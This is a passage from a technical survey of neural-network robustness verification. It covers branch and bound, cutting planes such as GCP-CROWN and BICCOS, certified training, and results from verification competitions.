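| Network | Verified by CROWN | Verified by β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
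| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR ConvSmall | 35.9% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR ConvBig | 42.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR ResNet | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

On the residual network, β-CROWN verified 24.8% of the images, which was every image that could be verified, but plain CROWN verified all but seven of them. Those seven did not require splitting either, because PRIMA, an incomplete verifier whose constraints link several neurons, also reached 24.8%. PRIMA averaged 1.7 seconds per image, against 1.6 for β-CROWN.

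This result provides little information about trees in residual networks, since hardly any problem needed one. For three quarters of the images, the network either misclassified the image or had a counterexample within ε. For the rest, the relaxation was almost always tight enough to verify the image without splitting. On MNIST ConvSmall, by contrast, plain CROWN failed to verify more than three quarters of the images that β-CROWN verified. Some of that gain comes from β-CROWN's adjustable slopes, which plain CROWN lacks.

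### Fewer branches through tighter relaxations

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, which combines constraints like PRIMA's with branch and bound. The paper argues that splitting works well on small networks with few unstable neurons, where one split simplifies the problem a lot. Each split achieves less in larger networks, or in networks not trained to be easy to verify, so MN-BaB spends more time on each subproblem to have fewer of them.

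In the gap model from the previous section, if each split gains 0.1, a relaxation that raises the root bound by 0.4 saves four levels. In a balanced tree, this divides the number of leaves by 16, so the relaxation reduces the total time as long as each subproblem takes less than 16 times as long to solve. On an easy problem with only two or three levels, the same relaxation might take longer than the splits it replaces.

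MN-BaB adds the new constraints to bound propagation in the same way that β-CROWN adds split constraints. Each constraint links the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in a layer and has a multiplier γ ≥ 0. When the backward pass reaches a layer, it adds each constraint's penalty, weighted by its γ, before it replaces the ReLUs with lines. Gradient ascent adjusts γ together with α and β.

MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose the next split. After the optimisation, a positive γ means that its constraint helps tighten the bound. For each neuron, MN-BaB adds up the effects of these constraints on its input and output, and prefers to split the neurons with the highest totals. The usual rules, including those of Bunel and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues, ignore these constraints when estimating the benefit of a split. MN-BaB can also adjust a split's expected benefit for the computation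 it would require, which can vary considerably between neurons.

MN-BaB supports residual layers as well as convolutions. Ferrari and colleagues report that it improved certified accuracy by up to 28% over earlier verifiers on difficult networks, which were also considerably more accurate than those in previous evaluations. They found that its tighter relaxation reduced the number of splits most on larger and less regularised networks, where each additional split helps less than the one before.

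### Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons

Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons before verification starts. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) proposed a direct method in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For each neuron, they add the term

−tanh(1 + lu)

to the loss that training minimises. If l and u have the same sign and are not too small, the term is close to −1. For the interval [−2, 2] it is close to 1. The term rises with −lu, which is twice the area of the neuron's triangle, so training moves intervals away from 0 or makes them narrower. Stable neurons made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of a speedup from setting many weights to zero.

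Current certified training usually has no separate term for stability. MTL-IBP, the method used to train the six classifiers in the 2026 benchmark mentioned in the first section, minimises a weighted sum of the loss on an adversarial example and the worst loss that interval arithmetic allows. Minimising the second loss favours narrow intervals, which tend to make neurons stable. Giving this loss more weight makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

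Ladner and colleagues report the results of α,β-CROWN's 1,000-second runs for each network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and α,β-CROWN can verify.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
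| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained and tested with the larger ε had fewer timeouts, although a larger ε usually makes a fixed network harder to verify. Training for a larger ε has to keep intervals narrow over a larger region, which probably stabilises more neurons. These networks were also less accurate, which reduces timeouts because a misclassified image needs no proof.

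At ε = 2/255, the wider network was more accurate than the narrower one but had a lower certified accuracy. It also had more than twice as many timeouts, which alone could explain the lower certified accuracy. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would have a certified accuracy of 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The verifier's time limit may therefore determine which network looks more robust.

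### What verifiers can handle in competition

The competition's largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The largest residual classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million. They classify images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. The table shows the share of problems solved, by proof or counterexample. The 2025 figures are from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are from Ladner and colleagues.

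| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Certified training, six convolutional networks | 60 | – | 63.3% | 55.0% |

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 100 problems in 2025 and 127 in 2026, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. Some of the improvement may be due to different images, since the benchmark picks them at random.

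These residual networks are a much better test of splitting than the residual network in Wang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, because the benchmark's designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. In 2026, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved none of the problems on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. It ran without a graphics processor, so it may have run out of time on some of them. The effect of splitting alone can't be determined from α,β-CROWN's winning proofs either, because α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, including some it learns from branches it has already closed.

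The certified-training benchmark has the lowest share of solved problems in the table because its designer deliberately included hard ones. Of its 60 problems, 18 had already timed out after 1,000 seconds, and the competition allowed an average of only 360 seconds per problem.

The share of problems solved across the whole competition is not a good measure of progress. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems in 2025 and 94% in 2026, but the number of benchmarks rose from 16 to 24.

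VGG-16 classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that branch-and-bound verifiers were still limited to models far from that scale. α,β-CROWN has now solved all 18 VGG-16 problems two years in a row, and in 2026 all 18 results were proofs. However, the problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and in the smallest ones nearly all the neurons in the early layers are stable from the start.

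## Cutting planes that tighten many subproblems at once

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that every true behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. Adding a cut removes those points, so an LP bound can rise but not fall. A split also removes false points, but it replaces one subproblem with two and helps only in the part of the tree below it. A cut adds no subproblems. If it holds for every input in the original region, it holds in every subproblem, so a verifier can derive it once and use it throughout the search.

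However, cuts make each bound slower to compute. In every subproblem that uses it, a cut adds a constraint to the LP or a multiplier for bound propagation to adjust. If the cut does not exclude the points where the relaxation reaches its minimum, this extra work does not improve the bound.

### A cut in the example network

In the example network, b ≤ a/2 for every x in [−1, 1].

| Input | b | a/2 |
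|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0 | x/2 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − 0.5 | x/2 |

The first two rows satisfy the inequality. In the third, a/2 − b equals (1 − x)/2, which is nonnegative because x is at most 1. The cut depends on the input region and would fail for x > 1.

The triangles give a − b a lower bound of −0.25, at the false point x = 0, a = 0, b = 0.25. The cut excludes this point, since it requires b ≤ 0 when a = 0. It also gives

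a − b ≥ a − a/2 = a/2 ≥ 0,

so the bound rises from −0.25 to its exact value, 0, without a split. Splitting neuron 2 gave bounds of 0 and 0.5, so the worse of the two was no better than this, and the verifier then had two subproblems instead of one.

No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can imply this constraint. Neuron 2 outputs 0 at x = −1 and 0.5 at x = 1, so any convex set for neuron 2 alone must contain the midpoint, x = 0 with b = 0.25. Any set for neuron 1 must contain its true output at x = 0, which is a = 0. Only a constraint that involves both a and b can rule out these two values occurring together. This is a simple case of the single-neuron barrier of Salman and colleagues.

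### The exact formulation of one ReLU

Some useful cuts involve only one neuron but use its individual inputs as well as their weighted sum z. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) give the example of a ReLU with pre-activation z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs lie in [0, 1]. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. The output can never exceed x₂/2, so adding that constraint rules out 0.25 at this point.

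Their formulation produces all such constraints. Let the neuron have weights wᵢ and bias w₀, and let pᵢ and rᵢ be the ends of input i's range at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest and largest. For every set I of inputs, the output v and phase indicator δ satisfy

v ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ(1 − δ)) + (w₀ + Σ′ wᵢrᵢ)δ,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second, Σ′, over the others. If δ = 0, the output is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of terms wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ), none of which is negative. If δ = 1, the output is z, and the right-hand side is z with each input outside I moved to the end of its range that makes z largest. The inequality therefore holds in both phases.

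Choosing all the inputs or none gives the two upper constraints of the ordinary encoding, v ≤ z − l(1 − δ) and v ≤ uδ. The other choices give new constraints. In the example, choosing only x₂ gives v ≤ x₂ − 0.5δ. Adding this inequality to v ≤ 0.5δ cancels δ and leaves v ≤ x₂/2.

Together with v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, these inequalities describe the neuron as tightly as any linear constraints can. Every corner of the resulting relaxation has δ equal to 0 or 1. None of the inequalities is redundant, and a neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of them. A first-layer neuron in the Base network has 48 inputs and therefore about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ inequalities.

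A solver can add these inequalities as needed rather than list them all. It starts with the ordinary encoding, solves the LP, and looks for the inequality that the solution violates most. This search takes time proportional to n, because the solver can decide separately whether each input belongs in I. Input i belongs in I if wᵢxᵢ is less than wᵢ(pᵢ(1 − δ) + rᵢδ). At the false point in the example, δ = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 for both inputs. Only x₂ is below it, so the search returns v ≤ x₂ − 0.5δ. The solver adds this inequality and solves the LP again.

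*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* obtains equally tight constraints, such as v ≤ x₂/2, that omit the phase indicator and are therefore easier to use in bound propagation. There can still be exponentially many of these constraints, but an algorithm can again find the most violated one in linear time.

The gain can be large when a neuron has many inputs. Suppose n inputs, each ranging over [−1, 1], all have weight 1, and half are set to 1 and half to −1. Then z = 0, and the triangle relaxation allows an output of n/2, but the exact formulation allows only the true output, 0.

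Anderson and colleagues tested their cuts in Gurobi on 100 robustness problems for an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, with a time limit of 30 minutes. The solver took a geometric mean of 174 seconds with their cuts in place of Gurobi's own. It took 1,233 seconds with Gurobi's cuts and timed out on 79 problems. Without any cuts, it timed out on all 100.

On a larger network, Anderson and colleagues compared the bounds before any split. The solver had to show that a rival class's lead over the correct class was below 0. Without cuts, the upper bound on this lead was 302 after 3 seconds. The new cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds, and Gurobi's cuts lowered it to 247 in 613 seconds. The new cuts gave nearly the same improvement far more quickly, but neither set brought the bound close to 0.

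### Constraints over several neurons

The exact formulation does not help with a − b in the example network, because neurons 1 and 2 have one input each and their triangles are already exact in this sense. The cut b ≤ a/2 comes from considering both neurons together. As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (x, a, b) follows a path with corners at (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5). The smallest convex set that contains this path is a tetrahedron, and its four faces give

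b ≥ 0,  a ≥ x,  b ≤ a/2,  3a − 2b ≤ x + 1.

The first two inequalities belong to the triangles, and the other two are cuts. The proof of the specification still needs the last cut. Since x is at most a, this cut implies 3a − 2b ≤ a + 1, so a − b ≤ 0.5. With both cuts, z₃ lies in [0.1, 0.6], so neuron 3 is stable and y is at least 0.1, which proves the specification without splitting.

Computing the smallest convex set quickly becomes impractical as the number of neurons and inputs grows. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) approximate this set for groups of neurons. They report verifying up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods. MN-BaB later combined such multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound.

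A newer approach computes such constraints for only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use a score adapted from a splitting rule to choose two or three neurons in one layer. They fix the coefficients of a constraint and look for the smallest constant that makes it valid. To do this, they compute a bound for every combination of the chosen neurons' phases and keep the weakest.

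The same procedure gives the cut b ≤ a/2. Neuron 2 cannot be active alone, and the largest value of b − a/2 is 0 in each of the other three cases, so the constant is 0. The method examines the same cases as a split would, but combines the results in one constraint and creates no additional subproblems.

Shmuel and Katz give each chosen neuron a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and require at least two to be nonzero. This gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, if a constraint and its negative are counted separately. Because the number grows this quickly, they use at most three neurons.

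They added the method to Marabou, a verifier based on a logic solver, and used it only for the initial bounds. The time limit was almost four hours.

| Networks | Problems | Solved with single-neuron bounds | With a few multi-neuron constraints | With constraints for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| With smooth functions | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |

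Computing constraints for nearly all neurons usually took too long, but on one network with smooth functions, Marabou solved all 36 problems with them and 29 with the selective method. On many easy problems, Marabou was fastest without any multi-neuron constraints. None of the six networks used only ordinary ReLUs, and the tests did not include α,β-CROWN, so they do not show whether the method would improve the strongest tools.

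### Cuts from mixed-integer solvers

Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX generate cuts for any problem with whole-number variables. A basic technique is rounding. If the constraints imply that the sum of three phase indicators is at most 2.4, the sum can be at most 2, because each indicator must be 0 or 1. This excludes fractional solutions such as 0.8 for all three. Mixed-integer rounding extends the idea to constraints that also contain continuous variables, such as a neuron's output. These methods can combine constraints from several layers without using the fact that the constraints describe a neural network.

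Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that a general-purpose solver could quickly finish some problems on which the best neural network verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. They attributed this to the solver's cuts. Bound propagation could not use most of these cuts, because they contained phase indicators or linked distant layers. The method they developed, GCP-CROWN, accepts any linear constraint of the form

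Σ (hᵀz + gᵀv + qᵀδ) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. The vectors h, g and q hold the cut's coefficients for each layer's pre-activations, outputs and phase indicators. For b ≤ a/2, g contains 1 for b and −1/2 for a, and everything else is 0. Split constraints also have this form. For z ≤ 0, the only nonzero coefficient is a 1 in h.

### How GCP-CROWN uses a cut

Each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0, as split constraints do in β-CROWN. The method adds β times the cut's left side minus d to the quantity it is minimising. For a − b with the cut b − a/2 ≤ 0, this gives

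a − b + β(b − a/2) = (1 − β/2)a − (1 − β)b.

When β is between 0 and 1, bound propagation replaces a with its lower line and b with its upper line. With the best slope, the bound is −0.25(1 − β), which rises from −0.25 at β = 0 to 0 at β = 1. The bound stays at 0 until β = 2. It then falls because the coefficient of a becomes negative and the method must use the upper line for a.

At each layer of a deeper network, the backward pass first adds the cut terms from g to the coefficients of the layer's outputs, then replaces the unstable ReLUs with lines, and then adds the cut terms from h to the coefficients of the pre-activations. A cut that spans five layers therefore affects the pass at all five, with the same β each time.

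The phase indicators need another step. Suppose an unstable neuron's output v has the coefficient −c, where c is positive, and the cuts give its indicator δ a total coefficient of t. The method needs a lower bound on −cv + tδ that depends only on z. It multiplies v ≤ uδ by c − π and v ≤ z − l(1 − δ) by π, for some π between 0 and c, and adds them. The terms with δ cancel if

π = (cu − t)/(u − l),

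and the result is

−cv + tδ ≥ −π(z − l).

Without cuts on the indicator, t is 0 and this is the upper side of the triangle. In β-CROWN, l and u alone determine that side. Here t also depends on the multipliers, so the optimiser can change the slope of the upper line as well as the lower one. If the formula gives a π outside the allowed range, the method uses the nearest allowed value and assumes the worst value of δ, either 0 or 1.

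For example, for the ReLU with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, proving v ≤ x₂/2 means showing that x₂/2 − v is never negative, but the triangle gives a bound of only −0.25. Adding the cut v + 0.5δ − x₂ ≤ 0 with a multiplier of 0.5 leaves −0.5v + 0.25δ. Then c = 0.5, t = 0.25 and π = 0, so the bound is 0.

As with split constraints, the bound is sound for any β ≥ 0, because the added term is zero or negative at every true behaviour of the network. Unlike β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN does not always reach the LP's value even with the best multipliers, because a formula sets each π without accounting for its effect on earlier layers.

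This argument assumes valid cuts and exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that GCP-CROWN's implementation ignores rounding errors. On one of the networks they built to exploit such errors, it wrongly reported 97 images as safe and stopped with an error on the other three.

### Running the solver alongside the search

Zhang and colleagues take their cuts from CPLEX because Gurobi cannot export its cuts. They turn off branching in CPLEX so that it only generates cuts, and run one copy for each rival class. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. At each step, the search collects any new cuts and uses them from then on. Until the first cut arrives, GCP-CROWN works the same as β-CROWN, so a slow solver does not hold up the search.

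CPLEX derives the cuts from the original problem, before any split, so they are valid in every subproblem. The cuts improve over time, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the search order. Most verifiers start with the subproblem that has the lowest bound, but GCP-CROWN starts with the subproblems closest to a proof, which may need no cuts, and leaves the hard ones until it has stronger cuts. It also starts with the easiest rival class.

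The table shows results on the same Base, Wide and Deep problems as before. The solver-only method gives Gurobi tight intermediate bounds and uses it for the rest of the verification.

| Network | Mean time (s), β-CROWN | Solver only | GCP-CROWN | Mean branches, β-CROWN | Solver only | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118.2 | 335.5 | 4.1 | 208,018 | 8,523 | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78.3 | 203.9 | 3.0 | 116,913 | 2,030 | 2,095 |
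| Deep | 5.7 | 76.9 | 3.9 | 41 | 1,364 | 111 |

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 problems, while β-CROWN timed out on five. On Base, GCP-CROWN averaged 4.1 seconds over all the problems, while β-CROWN averaged about 10.5 seconds even with its timeouts excluded. On Deep, which was already easy, GCP-CROWN used more branches than β-CROWN but was slightly faster.

A harder set from the 2021 competition, oval21, has 30 problems. An attack found counterexamples to three of them, so at most 27 could be proved. The best competition tools proved 11, the solver-only method 15 and GCP-CROWN 23. On 72 problems for residual networks, GCP-CROWN proved 63, α,β-CROWN proved 58 in the competition, and the solver-only method proved 46.

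Zhang and colleagues also repeated Wang and colleagues' tests on 200 images for each of seven networks. GCP-CROWN verified 1.5 to 6 percentage points more of the images than β-CROWN on every network, with a time limit of 200 seconds instead of 180. The average time per image rose on five of the seven networks.

### What the cuts looked like

In oval21, each of the 30 images has nine rival classes, which gives 270 questions. Bound propagation alone resolved all but 39. For these, CPLEX generated 65,647 cuts in total, between 318 and 4,162 per question.

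Before any split, the average lower bound on the 39 questions was −2.54. The cuts raised it by 0.51 on average and proved four of the questions immediately. For the rest, the benefit came from combining cuts with splits. In the gap model, with a gain of 0.1 per split, an improvement of 0.51 makes a balanced tree about 32 times smaller. The improvement ranged from 0.04 to 1.54, so some questions gained almost nothing before branching.

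All the cuts contained at least one phase indicator, and 99.5% involved variables from more than one layer. Earlier multi-neuron methods could not have produced most of them, because those methods work within a layer or between neighbouring layers.

### Large networks and newer sources of cuts

GCP-CROWN depends on the solver finding useful cuts in time. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) explain that the mixed-integer problem becomes harder as the network grows, and the solver may reach the time limit without returning any cuts. The verifier then gains nothing over β-CROWN, as happens on the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues therefore derive cuts from subproblems that the search has already closed, which needs no outside solver. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN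 used both kinds of cut in the 2025 competition.

Another way to use a solver on larger networks is to simplify the problem it receives. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) requires whole-number phase indicators for only some of the ReLUs and relaxes the others. With a 2,000-second limit, its hybrid method verified 9% more images than α,β-CROWN. The paper concludes that its method is significantly more accurate than GCP-CROWN, which gained only 2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the CIFAR-10 network that the paper uses for comparison. However, the paper did not run the two methods side by side because CPLEX was unavailable.

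*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) generates cuts for a verifier that uses special hardware to choose values for binary variables. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the verifier adds a cut that excludes it. Standard cuts were weak, and at ε = 0.12 the verifier needed an average of 1,578 calls to the hardware per problem. The new cuts use the fact that if linear constraints on n inputs contradict one another, some n + 1 of them already do. The tests had four inputs, so each cut needs at most five conditions and excludes many choices at once. The new cuts made the verifier about 13 times faster overall, and combining them with the standard ones reduced the total number of calls from 4,332 to 538. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, a cut could need as many as 3,073 conditions.

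## Learning from branches already refuted

When a verifier closes a subproblem, it has proved that no counterexample has all the phases fixed on the path to that subproblem. The methods described so far use this result only to discard the subproblem, but a verifier can also record it and apply it elsewhere in the search.

### The same fact as a clause and as a cut

A conflict clause requires any counterexample to differ from the refuted subproblem in at least one split. In the example network, neuron 1 cannot be inactive while neuron 2 is active, so the clause is "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is inactive".

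Phase indicators turn this into a linear constraint. Add up δ over the neurons that the search made active and 1 − δ over those it made inactive. In a real network, where every δ is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of splits that hold. A counterexample must break at least one split, so the sum can be at most the number of splits minus 1. Moving the constants to the right-hand side gives

Σ δ (active splits) − Σ δ (inactive splits) ≤ number of active splits − 1.

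BICCOS (Zhou et al., 2024) uses this cut, which it derives from closed subproblems. In the example, the cut is δ₂ − δ₁ ≤ 0, or δ₂ ≤ δ₁. Venus can find the same constraint by comparing the neurons' ranges, but BICCOS gets it from a subproblem that the search had to bound anyway.

The cuts in the previous section hold for every input in the region. A cut derived from a refutation holds for every counterexample, but it may exclude inputs that satisfy the specification. In the example, when the search splits neuron 2, both children close with a lower bound of 0.1 on y. Refuting the active child gives the cut δ₂ ≤ 0, and refuting the inactive child gives δ₂ ≥ 1. No input in the region satisfies both cuts, which proves that none is a counterexample. With such cuts, a positive lower bound still proves the specification, but the bound can be higher than the true minimum of y.

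### A valid cut that changes nothing

The cut δ₂ ≤ δ₁ does not improve the lower bound of −0.25 on a − b. The relaxation reaches this bound at x = 0, with a = 0 and b = 0.25. Neuron 2 has the interval [−1.5, 0.5] and z₂ = −0.5, so its indicator must satisfy

0.25 ≤ 0.5δ₂ and 0.25 ≤ −0.5 + 1.5(1 − δ₂).

The first inequality requires δ₂ ≥ 0.5 and the second requires δ₂ ≤ 0.5, so δ₂ = 0.5. For neuron 1, z₁ and a are 0, and the same constraints allow any δ₁ from 0 to 1. Setting δ₁ = 0.5 satisfies the cut, so the cut does not remove the false point.

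By contrast, the cut b ≤ a/2 raised this bound to 0 because it limits the outputs directly. The cut δ₂ ≤ δ₁ affects the outputs only through the indicators, and here neuron 1's indicator can take whatever value satisfies the cut.

The cut does help once the search splits neuron 1. In the inactive child, δ₁ = 0 forces δ₂ = 0, so b = 0 and the bound on a − b rises to 0, even if the verifier keeps neuron 2's old interval. In the active child, δ₁ = 1 and the cut has no effect.

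Cuts from more splits are weaker. A cut from k splits excludes a solution of the relaxation only if the solution's indicators agree with those splits by more than 1 − 1/k on average. This threshold is 0.5 for two splits and 0.95 for twenty. Indicators in a relaxation are often fractional, so a cut from many splits rarely excludes the false counterexample.

### Why a conflict does not help in its own tree

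An unmodified conflict cannot close any other open subproblem in the tree that produced it. Each of these subproblems takes the opposite phase at some split on the refuted path, so it already satisfies the clause.

The same is true of the cut. Suppose the refuted path made a neuron active and another subproblem makes it inactive. That neuron's δ is then 0, so the other active indicators sum to at most the number of active splits minus 1, and the cut holds whatever values they take. If the refuted path made the neuron inactive and the other subproblem makes it active, its δ is 1, and subtracting it lowers the total by 1, so the cut again holds.

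For example, suppose the search splits neuron 1 and then splits neuron 2 in the inactive child. It refutes the subproblem with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, and learns the cut δ₂ ≤ δ₁. The sibling has δ₂ = 0 and the other branch has δ₁ = 1, so both already satisfy the cut. If the search restarted with this cut, it could skip the split on neuron 2.

### How BICCOS makes its cuts useful

BICCOS first tries to shorten each conflict by dropping splits that the refutation did not need. Suppose the search closes the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 2 are both active, with a lower bound of 0.1 on y. The unmodified cut is δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. If the verifier removes the split on neuron 1 and recomputes the bound with refreshed intervals, it still gets 0.1, so it can replace the cut with δ₂ ≤ 0. This fixes neuron 2 as inactive in every subproblem, including those where neuron 1 is inactive.

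BICCOS scores each split based on how much the lower bound rose when the search added it. It keeps every split whose constraint has a positive multiplier, drops the lowest-scoring of the others, and recomputes the bound with the remaining splits. If the bound is still positive, the shorter combination is also a conflict. If not, BICCOS cannot use the shorter cut.

The check is necessary because a split may matter even if its multiplier is zero. The multiplier measures only the effect of the inequality z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, but the split also replaces the neuron's triangle with an equation. Zhou and colleagues could repeat the shortening, but in their experiments they did it once per conflict, with a drop setting of 50%, and only during the first 40 rounds of the search.

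BICCOS also merges cuts. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be active, and neuron 1 cannot be active while neuron 2 is inactive, then neuron 1 cannot be active. With indicators, adding δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 and δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0 gives 2δ₁ ≤ 1. Because δ₁ is either 0 or 1, it must be 0.

Another remedy is to start several shallow trees with different first splits. A conflict from one tree may be useful in another, where the search has not yet split the same neurons. In each of five rounds, BICCOS splits the 50 most promising subproblems in different ways to produce 400 new ones. It then continues with only the tree it has expanded most often.

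The main search visits subproblems near the root first, because they have fewer splits and so produce shorter cuts. This order makes no difference in β-CROWN when the specification holds, but in BICCOS an early cut can shrink the rest of the tree.

GCP-CROWN could not use these cuts because it did not allow for indicators that the search had already fixed. Editing every cut for every subproblem would take too long. BICCOS instead changes the backward pass so that a fixed indicator contributes a constant, which lets all subproblems share one list of cuts. If the list is empty, the method is the same as β-CROWN.

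### What BICCOS gained

On the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS verified 125 of the 200 problems, compared with 119 for β-CROWN. On TinyImageNet, it verified 140 of 200, compared with 135. GCP-CROWN with CPLEX's cuts verified 119 and 134, respectively. The networks in these benchmarks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, and CPLEX could not solve even the first LP within 200 seconds. Clipping later achieved similar gains without using refuted branches.

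Zhou and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. The table shows the percentage of problems verified. The automatic version decides for each problem whether to use several trees, CPLEX's cuts or both.

| Problems | β-CROWN | CPLEX cuts | Derived cuts | Derived cuts, several trees | Automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
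| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |

The largest gain over β-CROWN in the table is on CNN-B-Adv, from 47.5% to 54.5%. Most of this gain came from the derived cuts, which alone reached 52.0%. Adding several trees raised this to 52.5%, or one more image out of 200, so the results do not support the paper's claim that searching several trees explains the gain. The rest appeared only in the automatic version, probably because it can also use CPLEX's cuts. Over all ten sets of problems in this comparison, searching several trees improved on the derived cuts alone in two, made no difference in four and did worse in four.

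Derived cuts do not replace a solver's cuts on small networks. Of the 30 problems in the oval22 benchmark, β-CROWN verified 20, derived cuts alone verified 22, CPLEX's cuts verified 25, and the automatic version verified 26.

The cuts usually made the trees smaller. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, the average number of branches on hard problems fell from 63,810 with β-CROWN to 18,614 with derived cuts. On TinyImageNet it hardly changed (907 against 903), and on CNN-A-Mix-4 it rose from 1,566 to 26,609. If each average covers only the problems that the method solved, part of this rise may come from the eight additional, presumably difficult images that BICCOS verified there.

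Searching several trees takes about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the conflicts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard problems. This extra work delays the answer on problems that β-CROWN can solve in a few seconds. With a very short time limit, the run may end before the cuts save as much time as this work took.

### How a SAT solver uses clauses

BICCOS adds a conflict to the relaxation as a constraint. A satisfiability (SAT) solver instead uses it as a clause, a set of conditions of which at least one must be true. The solver represents each neuron's phase by a true-or-false variable and searches for values that satisfy all the clauses. If all but one of the conditions in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true, so the solver can fix that neuron's phase without computing any bounds. This may determine further phases. If the clauses force a neuron to be both active and inactive,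 the current combination of phases is impossible.

An example in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) shows how the solver also derives new clauses. Call the neurons A to E, and suppose the solver has these facts:

- If A is active, B is active.
- If A is active and E is inactive, C is active.
- If B is active, D is active.
- C and D cannot both be active.

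The search makes E inactive in its third split and A active in its sixth. The first three facts then imply that B, C and D are active, which contradicts the last fact. The solver traces the contradiction back to these two splits alone, so it records a new clause: A is inactive or E is active.

The search returns to the third split and undoes everything after it. Because E is still inactive, the new clause immediately makes A inactive. The fourth and fifth splits had nothing to do with the contradiction, so the search can skip their other phases with A active. Ordinary branch and bound would have closed one leaf and kept the other branches of both splits open.

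The solver derives each new clause by resolution, which combines two clauses that contain opposite conditions on the same neuron and removes that neuron. Merging the two BICCOS cuts above is an example. The search ends when the clauses contradict each other without any splits. In the example network, refuting both phases of neuron 2 produces the clauses "neuron 2 is active" and "neuron 2 is inactive", which completes the proof.

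### From Planet and Reluplex to NeuralSAT

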